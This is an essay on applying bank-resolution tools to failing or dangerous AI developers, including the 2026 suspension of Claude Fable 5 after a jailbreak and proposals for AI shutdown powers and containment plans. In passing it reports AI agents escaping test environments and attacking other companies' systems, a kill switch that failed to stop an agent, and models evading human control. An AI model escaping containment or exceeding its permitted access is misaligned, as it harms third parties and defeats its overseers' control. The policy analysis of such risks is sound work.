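OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so they would probably file under Chapter 11 and keep operating. The filing would stop most suppliers from cancelling their contracts because of the bankruptcy. Lehman's trading partners could cancel under an exemption for financial contracts, which does not normally cover contracts for computing capacity. But the developer must pay for what it uses after filing, and a cloud company that isn't paid can ask the court to let it stop service.

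The developer can also reject a contract it no longer wants. The supplier then becomes an unsecured creditor with a claim for its loss. If $100 billion remains on a contract and the supplier can rent the same computers to others for $70 billion, it can claim about $30 billion. If unsecured creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, it receives $6 billion. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom come to about $161 billion and its Google commitment to about $121 billion, so such claims could outweigh all others and give the suppliers most of the influence over any plan. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also intends to set up its own data centres, so a future court might have to dispose of buildings as well.

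The developer's model weights would be an asset like any other trade secret, and the officials in charge would have a duty to raise money from them. They might sell the weights more than once, since a file can be copied. If one buyer offered $10 billion for sole ownership and four offered $4 billion each for a copy, the creditors would prefer the $16 billion. Four companies would then have to protect the weights from theft, but that would not be a reason to refuse the sale under the ordinary duty to creditors.

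An older model might attract no bids. Bankruptcy law allows officials to abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. In 1986 the US Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic*, a case about sites full of contaminated oil. It ruled that officials may not abandon property in breach of a law that protects the public from an identified hazard. The ruling would stop officials from abandoning model weights only if a legislature had already passed such a law covering them.

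Customer data has more protection. If a company's privacy policy promised not to pass on personal information, an American court can approve a sale that breaks the promise only after hearing from an independent privacy ombudsman. The genetic-testing company 23andMe went through this process after filing for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a non-profit led by its co-founder bought the business for $305 million over the objections of several states. Data from European users would remain subject to European law. An AI developer's stored conversations would attract bidders, who could use them to train new models.

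Staff are the hardest asset for a court to keep. They can resign, and with their shares worth little, they would have less reason to stay. American law restricts retention bonuses for a bankrupt company's executives, and puts only about $17,000 of each employee's recent unpaid wages ahead of ordinary creditors' claims. About 500 Lehman employees stayed to help close its British companies when few banks were hiring, but engineers who know how to run a frontier model would have job offers within days.

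### Who could buy the weights, and who would have to approve

A buyer needs enough computers to run the model and enough security to protect it, which limits the field to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX and perhaps a rival developer or a government-backed investor. If Anthropic failed, Google could be a creditor, shareholder, owner of the computers, distributor of the product and bidder at once. It would know more than other bidders and might gain from a low price.

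The approvals a sale needs depend on the buyer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can review a foreign purchase for security risks, even in a bankruptcy. It has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. When the American battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang won the auction, and CFIUS cleared the sale the following January. A123's contracts with the US government went to a separate American buyer.

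Britain has a similar law, and AI is one of the 17 sectors in which a buyer must notify the government and wait for its approval, so the law would apply to the sale of a British company in the group. The US Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply.

CFIUS does not examine a sale to a purely American buyer, even if that buyer has poor defences against theft. Competition authorities would examine it, and they might object to losing one of so few developers. Their first waiting period in an American bankruptcy sale is 15 days, half the usual time, but a full investigation can last for months. All of these reviews take longer than a weekend, so somebody has to run the service in the meantime.

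### Bank tools that would help

Continuity clauses would be the easiest to adopt, because they need no new law. A developer could promise its customers several months of service after a failure, and its suppliers could agree in advance to provide computers on the same terms to whoever takes over. Software companies sometimes leave a copy of their source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to customers if the company fails. Doing the same with model weights would be reckless, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell Claude to their own cloud customers, so a licence to continue for six months would preserve much of the service without sending the weights anywhere new.

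Stays are less necessary than the Lehman example suggests. American bankruptcy law already blocks most cancellations that a filing would trigger, and Britain adopted a similar rule for suppliers in 2020. Neither rule covers the period before a filing, when a missed payment or a change of owner may let a supplier withdraw. A developer's cloud contracts should therefore state that they pass to a successor.

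A bridge company is possible even without a resolution authority, if somebody pays for it. General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. By 10 July a new company financed by the US and Canadian governments had bought its best businesses and left most of its debts behind. The court could approve the sale so fast because officials had worked on it for months and there was no other serious bidder. An AI developer's bridge company would need its own access to computers, a small team of engineers and a contract with whoever holds the model weights.

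A list of buyers vetted in advance could save the most time. The authorities would check which companies have the computers and security to take over the model weights, and which would raise competition or foreign-ownership problems. CFIUS and competition authorities judge actual deals, so the check could not bind them, but it would make an auction less likely to end with a winner the government rejects.

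### Paying for the wind-down

Bail-in would help a developer less than any other bank resolution tool. It restores a bank's solvency by reducing its debts, and once depositors trust the bank again, its income can cover its costs. A frontier developer may spend more than it earns every month, even if it has no debt.

Suppose a developer has $3 billion in cash and owes bondholders $20 billion at 6% interest. It takes in $1 billion a month and spends $2.5 billion, including $100 million of interest, so its cash will last two months. An authority then carries out a bail-in, converting all the bonds into shares. The company no longer pays interest, but it still loses $1.4 billion a month, so its cash lasts only about four days longer.

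Stopping most of the computing would help far more. Tom's Hardware estimated that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. An administrator could stop training new models and keep the existing ones running, but would need cash on hand to do so, because suppliers would want payment in advance and customers might leave or pay late.

The developer could set that money aside beforehand. Suppose essential services cost $300 million a month, and guarding the weights and keeping key staff costs $50 million. The $50 million would cover salaries of $1 million a year for 400 people and leave nearly $17 million a month for secure storage.

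| $ million | Each month | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | 300 | 1,800 |
| Custody and staff | 50 | 300 |
| Total | 350 | 2,100 |

The $2.1 billion reserve assumes that customers pay nothing. If they paid $200 million a month for the first three months, $1.5 billion would be enough.

These amounts are small compared with a real developer's costs. Anthropic spent $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If 27% of that served paying customers, the service cost about $900 million a month. Running all of it for six months, with the same custody costs, would take $5.7 billion. The $2.1 billion would pay for a third of the service. The reserve would also last only if the other contracts were ended quickly. Anthropic's agreements with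 SpaceX alone come to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), so paying them in full would exhaust the reserve in three weeks.

The company must not be able to spend the reserve on anything else. If the money is in its ordinary bank account, managers will use it in the last months to stay open, and creditors will claim whatever is left. A separate trustee could hold it, but only if the company pays in early, because a court can reverse some payments made shortly before a bankruptcy. A $2.1 billion reserve would take less than 2% of the cash Anthropic held in September 2026, and it equals about 17 days of OpenAI's expected cash loss for the year. A regulator would have to ask for the money while investors were still willing to fund the company.

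Without a reserve, the developer would have to borrow. In an American bankruptcy a new lender can rank ahead of existing creditors, but the most likely lenders are the cloud companies, which may also be bidders. An industry fund like the one that protects American bank deposits would have few contributors, and the loss of confidence that made one developer fail could leave the others short of cash too.

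The government is the only remaining source of money. It could lend to the bankrupt company, with the loan repaid before older debts and limited to essential services and custody. This would be a fraction of the support that people feared in November 2025. Shareholders would still lose their money, and the lenders who financed the chips would lose money if their collateral did not cover their loans.

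## If an AI developer is closed because its systems are dangerous

Bank authorities step in to keep services running, but a government that closes an AI developer on safety grounds wants to stop at least some of the developer's services. A bank's assets are mostly claims recorded in ledgers, which an authority can change with one order. Model weights are harder to control because anyone who holds them can copy them. Bank authorities also usually start work on Friday evening, when banks close, but AI services keep running through the weekend.

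The nearest real case came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. Anthropic was solvent, its other models stayed on sale, and the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. But one government had stopped a service used around the world without an agreed plan for doing so.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

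Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. In a letter that Anthropic received on Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restriction was necessary.

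Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, the company said it would comply but argued that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

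Lutnick probably used export law because he had no better legal tool. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the government wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, and cites reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily. But no American agency can recall an AI model as a regulator might recall a medicine. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is meant for directing production. Export law does apply to foreigners, so the order restricted access by nationality instead of danger, and would have barred a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

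Even this legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a statute on interim controls for emerging technologies, and a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user receives only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The government might reply that a foreign company could train its own model on those answers, but export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert could work backwards from it to the source code.

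The models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 returned only for vetted American organisations at first, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

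### What users lost

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was suspended, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. The suspension is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a government withdrew a model that hospitals and banks had built into their systems a year earlier.

Legion, a Californian company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government and said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. Companies whose software automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model may have lost service even though they never chose Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to check their promises to customers, their data rules and any industry regulations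 before moving work to Opus 4.8.

Organisations outside the United States that used Mythos 5 lost more, because its value lay in skills that Anthropic's older models lacked. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), European governments, companies and research institutions in Project Glasswing lost access without notice, as did NATO. The article also lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, though it says Anthropic was still negotiating the agency's access a few days earlier. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but that gave British officials no say in the decision.

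The European Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis disagrees, because Americans lost the models too, but he accepts that Europe's dependence is real and that Washington should at least have given its allies notice. The equivalent in bank resolution would be a home authority acting without telling the host authorities.

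### Keeping part of the service

Anthropic's older models served some of the functions of a bridge institution. Anthropic's customers kept their accounts, as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did after the move to a bridge bank, and they also kept most of the service's capabilities. A government that stops one dangerous model can therefore still protect many of the people who rely on its developer.

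No new company was needed in June, because the alleged fault was in one model's safeguards and Anthropic's managers could fix it. If the danger came from the managers, for example because they had left the weights poorly guarded or ignored their own safety rules, an authority would not want them to run the older models either. It would need a real bridge company, with its own staff and computers and the right to use the older weights.

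A government can also stop research and leave the products alone. The choice affects the developer's chances of survival. For example, a hypothetical developer takes in $1.5 billion a month, 60% of it from its newest model. It spends $1.7 billion a month, nearly all under contracts it cannot cancel, and has $3.3 billion in cash.

| What the government stops | Revenue a month | Loss a month | Cash lasts |
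|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion | 16 months |
| Training of the next model | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion | 16 months |
| Sale of the newest model | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion | 3 months |
| Sale of all models | Nothing | $1.7 billion | Under 2 months |

Halting training does not affect customers at first, but the developer keeps paying for idle computers and may later lose sales to rivals. Withdrawing the newest model for 19 days, about as long as the Fable 5 suspension, would lose this developer roughly $570 million in sales, which it could survive. If the withdrawal became permanent and customers did not move to the older models, the developer would run out of money within three months, and the authority would then face a financial failure as well.

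Officials who know this may hesitate to act. The Swiss authorities avoided a resolution in 2023 partly because they feared its effects on markets, and a safety authority could have similar fears about a developer's lenders. The June suspension doesn't show whether officials would hesitate for this reason, because nobody expected it to bankrupt Anthropic.

### Closing time and borders

Bank authorities prefer to close banks on weekends because customers and markets are mostly quiet while officials value the assets and look for a buyer. Stopping a model requires none of that work, and Anthropic did it in an evening. The weekend still helped some users. Lutnick's letter arrived at 11:21 p.m. on Friday in Paris and 6:21 a.m. on Saturday in Tokyo, so an office that used Fable 5 only on weekdays had two days to switch, but a security team that used Mythos 5 around the clock had no time.

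A safety authority may not be able to wait for a weekend to close a developer, as bank authorities usually do when they close a bank. If it learns on a Tuesday that a model is dangerous, waiting until Friday would prolong the danger by three days. Announcing the halt in advance could be worse, because some users would rush to exploit the dangerous ability and an employee might copy the weights. Bank authorities also prepare in secret, for the similar reason that advance notice could start a bank run.

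Borders matter much less for stopping a service than for resolving a bank. FINMA needed foreign courts and regulators to accept the conversion of Credit Suisse's bonds, but the US government needed no foreign recognition in June, because Anthropic controlled access to the models and could switch them off everywhere. A host authority in banking can hold on to the local subsidiary's cash, whereas foreign governments had nothing comparable to hold and could only ask the US government to reverse its decision.

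### Judging that a model is dangerous

Exactly when a bank becomes non-viable is open to dispute. FINMA, for example, found Credit Suisse non-viable although it met its capital requirements. But everyone involved agreed on what to measure: the bank's cash, how fast customers were withdrawing it, and how much the bank could still borrow. FINMA had the legal power to see these figures and decide whether the bank was viable.

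In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce it too. According to Christakis, senior officials had considered the jailbreak serious, but the New York Times later reported that some of those involved had come to see the document behind the alarm as misleading. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

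The government's process made this worse. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control agency, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications receive (S&P Global, 2026). He said the assessment came from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers later tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong, though strong safeguards can still have gaps.

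Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, also had an interest in the outcome because it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. In March the Defense Secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company had gone to court over it, so it is hard to rule out that officials had motives besides safety.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They asked whether other models had the same ability, who had evaluated the model, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the restriction lifted. A law on safety closures would need to answer these questions in advance. The last one is easier in bank law, because a resolved bank that has enough capital and cash can reopen.

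Existing definitions help only a little. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines catastrophic risk by whether an incident kills at least 50 people, involves a chemical or biological weapon, or causes losses above $1 billion through theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Officials still have to judge how likely such harm is before it happens. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people could find and use it. The scale would have helped in June, but it would not cover a model that pursues its own aims. The companies writing it are also ones that might face a halt.

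One advantage of a halt over a bank resolution is that officials can undo it. When a resolution cancels shares, the law offers compensation instead of restoring them. Anthropic still had the weights and returned the model to service a day after Lutnick lifted the controls. So it makes sense to halt a model on weaker evidence than a bank authority would need, if the halt is short.

Suppose a halt costs users $50 million a day, and officials see a 5% chance that the model will otherwise cause $10 billion of damage in the next few weeks. The expected damage is $500 million, so a halt of up to ten days is worth its cost. If tests in the first three days cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected damage falls to $50 million, and the officials should lift the halt by the next day. In any real case, these numbers would be guesses. The calculation also assumes that the company stays solvent, since an insolvent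 company could not simply resume service.

### The proposals for a shutdown power

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely. Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that he gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. His order placed no new shutdown requirements on developers.

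iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a Russian news report, compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals for stopping dangerous AI. On 15 October Anthropic suggested letting the state's attorney general ask a court for a temporary pause if an independent check confirms a risk of catastrophic harm. The pause could cover a model's release, its use inside the company or its further development. On 20 October OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. The measures might include stopping a training run, isolating an agent or suspending a service. Cloud companies and businesses that deploy a model would share the duty according to what each controls.

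OpenAI's approach would be faster, because the people who run the model could act within minutes. But it would rely on a company to stop its own product, and perhaps lose a lot of money by doing so. Anthropic's approach would leave the decision to a court, but a judge who needs an independent assessment first could take days or weeks. A state could adopt both proposals, but they would not cover a case where a company refuses to act and there is no time for a hearing.

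The experts filled that gap on 18 November by recommending that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. There is some reason to require this demonstration, since Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up whose kill switch failed to stop an agent. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human input.

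None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra has been elected to succeed Newsom as governor. California's reach is also limited, because a developer based there could move its research to another state or country, much as UBS is considering moving its headquarters to escape Swiss capital rules.

Congress has its own proposals, including the AI Kill Switch Act. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has a detailed proposal for a federal power under which senior officials named in the law could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall it. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. ARI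 also wants developers to say in their published safety rules when they would stop, so that officials would rarely need the power.

| | Who decides | Ground for acting | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank resolution under the Key Attributes | A resolution authority | The bank is no longer viable and has no reasonable prospect of recovery | Compensation afterwards |
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | The Commerce Secretary | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A customer sued afterwards |
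| Anthropic's proposal to California | A court, at the attorney general's request | An independently confirmed risk of catastrophic harm | Decides before the halt |
| ARI's federal proposal | Senior officials | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | The order lapses unless the government goes to court within 72 hours |

ARI's proposal fits a short halt best. Officials can act on early evidence and then have three days to find enough to satisfy a judge.

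The June method is still available. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models. In June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

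In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body to test new models before release. TechCentral, a South African news site, points out that the government could still act outside that body's rules, and that no African government would have a say in it.

### Custody of the weights after a halt

Switching a service off leaves the weights on the developer's computers. The simplest course is to seal them, so that the developer or an appointed custodian guards them and nobody uses them without permission. Investigators can then study the model, and the service can resume if the danger proves small or the developer fixes it. At the $50 million a month assumed in the earlier example, two years of custody would cost $1.2 billion, which a company that has had to withdraw its products may not have. If the developer goes bankrupt, its creditors will also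 press for the weights to be sold.

Deleting the weights ends the expense, and is safer than sealing them if the custodian is likely to be robbed. But it is hard to prove that no copy survives elsewhere, and if a thief already has one, defenders would have nothing left to study. Deletion would also destroy evidence of what the model could do, which a court might want. In the week of the California recommendations, for example, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

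The authority could instead transfer the weights to a government laboratory or another developer. The recipient would need strong security, and enough computers if it meant to run the model. Other governments might object if the home government received the weights, especially if the model was dangerous because it was good at cyberattacks. Transferring the weights to a rival would give that company a reason to report problems at its competitors.

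American law more clearly restricts giving foreigners a model's weights than letting them use the model. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology under the export rules. So the US government could probably stop a developer from sending its weights to a foreign custodian, even if a court found that it could not stop foreigners from using the model.

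Safe custody also depends on people who understand the model. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. It had a new filter ready within about two weeks of the order. But the order also covered its foreign employees, and Lutnick's exemption for them two weeks later applied only to Mythos 5. A safety order should name the staff who may keep working on the model, whatever their nationality, and someone has to keep paying them.

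### Copies abroad and open models

The developer may not hold the only copy of a dangerous model. Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as on its own sites. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find out whether a cloud provider might keep sending requests to a suspended model. A halt therefore has to bind the developer's cloud partners too, through their contracts or an order addressed to them.

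The danger is greater if a copy of the weights is in a country whose government disagrees with the halt. A host authority that seizes a bank's cash leaves less for the rest of the bank, whereas a developer whose weights are seized still has its own copy. The host therefore takes no money from anyone by keeping the service running, but it exposes other countries to the risk. Suppose the service is worth $2 billion to the host, and running it creates $5 billion of expected damage, a tenth of it in the host country. The host gains a net $1.5 billion by keeping the service on, while other countries bear $4.5 billion of the expected damage.

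Bank authorities have used internal TLAC, which places money in the host country, to make the host more willing to wait. Money would not help much here because the host wants the service itself. Offering the host a safe older model could help, as could agreeing before any weights leave the home country that both governments will respect a halt. A developer could also keep its weights at home and serve foreign customers from there, but those customers would then depend entirely on the home government, as they did in June.

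No such agreement would work for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese developer Zhipu did with its latest model. No authority can recall the copies, as TechCentral notes, and OpenAI told California that a developer cannot always switch off copies on other people's computers. A government could order cloud companies to stop hosting the model, but that would inconvenience ordinary customers more than someone who had downloaded it to do harm. Any danger therefore has to be found before the weights are published. Under Hassabis's proposal, which would cover open models, developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release.

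Others see the restrictions on open models as the threat. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council warned that talk of existential risk was helping to justify restricting access to the most advanced models, which limits competition and makes independent audits harder. The Fable 5 suspension made this view more persuasive outside the United States. The US government cannot switch off a downloaded model, so a government that lost access in June has a practical reason to prefer a downloadable one, even though its own safety authority could not withdraw it either.

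## What a living will and a crisis management group for an AI developer would contain

When Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic in June 2026, nobody had agreed in advance which governments to warn, which customers most needed a substitute, or who could keep working on the two models. Officials try to settle such questions for a global bank years ahead, through a living will and a crisis management group. Several proposals for governing AI borrow from finance, but they focus mostly on testing models and stopping dangerous ones.

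### Proposals that borrow from finance

Macro-prudential rules address risks that build up across a whole industry, such as many banks holding the same bad loans. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes applying them to the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. These often include the developers' most capable models, and existing rules mostly don't cover them. Developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous findings to a national coordinator, who would pass them to expert groups that already have response plans.

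The rest of the proposal resembles capital rules. The higher a model scored for risk, the more independent testing and the tighter the security its developer would have to provide. The main score, which Mehta calls effective compute-at-risk, is

ECAR = C × A × R.

Here *C* is the computing used to train the model, *A* is how autonomously it can act, and *R* is its reach among users and other systems. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Suppose a model has a *C* of 100 and an *A* of 0.8. While only a few researchers use it, *R* might be 0.05 and the score 4. If the company connects it to its customers' systems and *R* rises to 0.6, the score becomes 48. Mehta would also set a minimum for *R*, so that a powerful model in a sealed test environment doesn't count as harmless.

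Mehta proposes a top tier, like the G-SIB list, for companies whose failure or compromise would affect the whole industry. The equivalent of a living will is a set of plans for "safely interrupting or retiring dangerous models", which should also reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. National coordinators would cooperate through mutual recognition agreements and a common reporting format. But Mehta describes the plans in one row of a table and doesn't say what would happen to the developer's contracts, staff or customers abroad.

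Ball and Ramakrishnan would also regulate the company as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets and watches for sabotage by employees. A living will could fit this approach because it also describes a company, but they don't say whether developers should write one.

Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on Finra, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral, independent experts would hold a majority on its board, and it would test models for cyber, biological and deception risks. Passing the tests could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September. The body would decide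 whether a model was ready for release and oversee the repair of flaws found later, but it would have no role if the company had to close.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the government should have over a model's release. In a blueprint published in June 2026 and examined by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, OpenAI proposed that a federal evaluator test each new model before release but have no power to block it. The developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release.

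None of these proposals describes how to wind down a developer in several countries at once, so the plan and group sketched below are original adaptations of the banking versions.

### What developers already have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and respond to critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, but will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office for AI developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, the bank regulator that FINMA invited into Credit Suisse's crisis management group.

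OpenAI's blueprint would write both laws and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law, then stop the states from making their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress could override the states quickly, but the federal system would depend on testing methods and auditors that don't exist yet. There might then be a period when neither system works.

The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries this risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that both SB 53 and the code require developers to deal with loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human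 oversight.

Companies have also made voluntary promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published safety policies. But a company can rewrite its own policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that the largest developers had weakened important commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. Mehta points out that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite replaced its pledges to pause with roadmaps and risk reports, and sees this as a reason to require formal plans.

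In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, published a review of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The review checked, among other things, whether each company had a containment plan, which would be an important part of any AI living will. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, such a plan is a protocol written in advance for when a developer finds a model trying to evade human control. It specifies which of the model's permissions to withdraw, who may keep working with it and on what terms, and when to switch it off completely.

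Most of the five companies had neither published nor demonstrated such a plan. OpenAI scored highest, 3 out of 5, because it had repeatedly stopped work after safety incidents, though it had no formal public plan for future incidents. Anthropic and Meta did worst on publishing a plan. According to Guidelight, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 did not mention restricting a model's deployment as a possible response to misaligned behaviour.

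OpenAI said it has a process for restricting a model or taking it offline, and that it has used this process. Anthropic said it would first assess the risk to decide whether containment was appropriate. Google said the review missed some of its safety measures, but did not answer when asked if it had an unpublished plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one.

Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) points out that Guidelight used only public material, so a low mark doesn't prove that a company has no plan. One reason a company might keep its plan private, according to Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, is that customers can sue it for misleading advertising if it breaks a specific public promise. A regulator could avoid this problem by collecting the plans in confidence, as American bank regulators do with the sensitive part of a living will.

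### The plan, item by item

Kestrel Row is an invented AI developer headquartered in Toronto. It has no computing capacity of its own. Cloud companies in Norway and Singapore run its models for business customers, and a subsidiary in London does research. Kestrel Row sells an older model, K3, and a newer one, K4.

An AI developer's living will would start with a map of the group, showing what each company does, which contracts and staff it has, and which officials have power over it. A developer that sells shares to the public has to disclose part of this, as Anthropic did, but a private one may disclose very little. The EU AI Act requires developers from outside the Union to appoint a representative there, so European officials have at least a point of contact.

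The next item is a register of model weights. It would list every copy of K3 and K4, including backups, copies held by cloud companies, copies researchers use for tests, and versions saved during training. For each copy, it would list who can open it and how quickly they could seal it. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but not where they keep them. The register should be confidential, because a public one would help thieves.

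For computing contracts, the plan would record who owns each data centre, how either side can end the contract, and whether a successor could take it over. It would also list the make of chip each model runs on, since an administrator who lost one supplier could move the model only to compatible computers. European officials can ask how much computing a developer used to train a model, but that figure would be little help in finding where the model runs for customers. Separate clauses should commit the cloud company to stopping a named model when the home authority orders a safety closure, and to keeping the service running after a financial failure as long as somebody pays.

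Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to list the customers that could not do without its models. Kestrel Row would struggle to write one, because the cloud companies resell its models and other businesses build them into their own products. It could instead invite customers to register. A hospital, for example, would tell Kestrel Row how long it needs to switch to another model, and in return Kestrel Row would help it test K3 as a fallback.

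The plan must also name the managers who can order a model stopped, their deputies for nights and holidays, and the public authorities who can overrule them. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain a technical means of emergency shutdown. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order.

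That fine may be too small. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a fifth of that came from its newest model, withdrawing the model would cost it $37 million a day, nearly twice the fine. Disobeying could also bring lawsuits and damage a company's reputation, but the company might hope to win in court.

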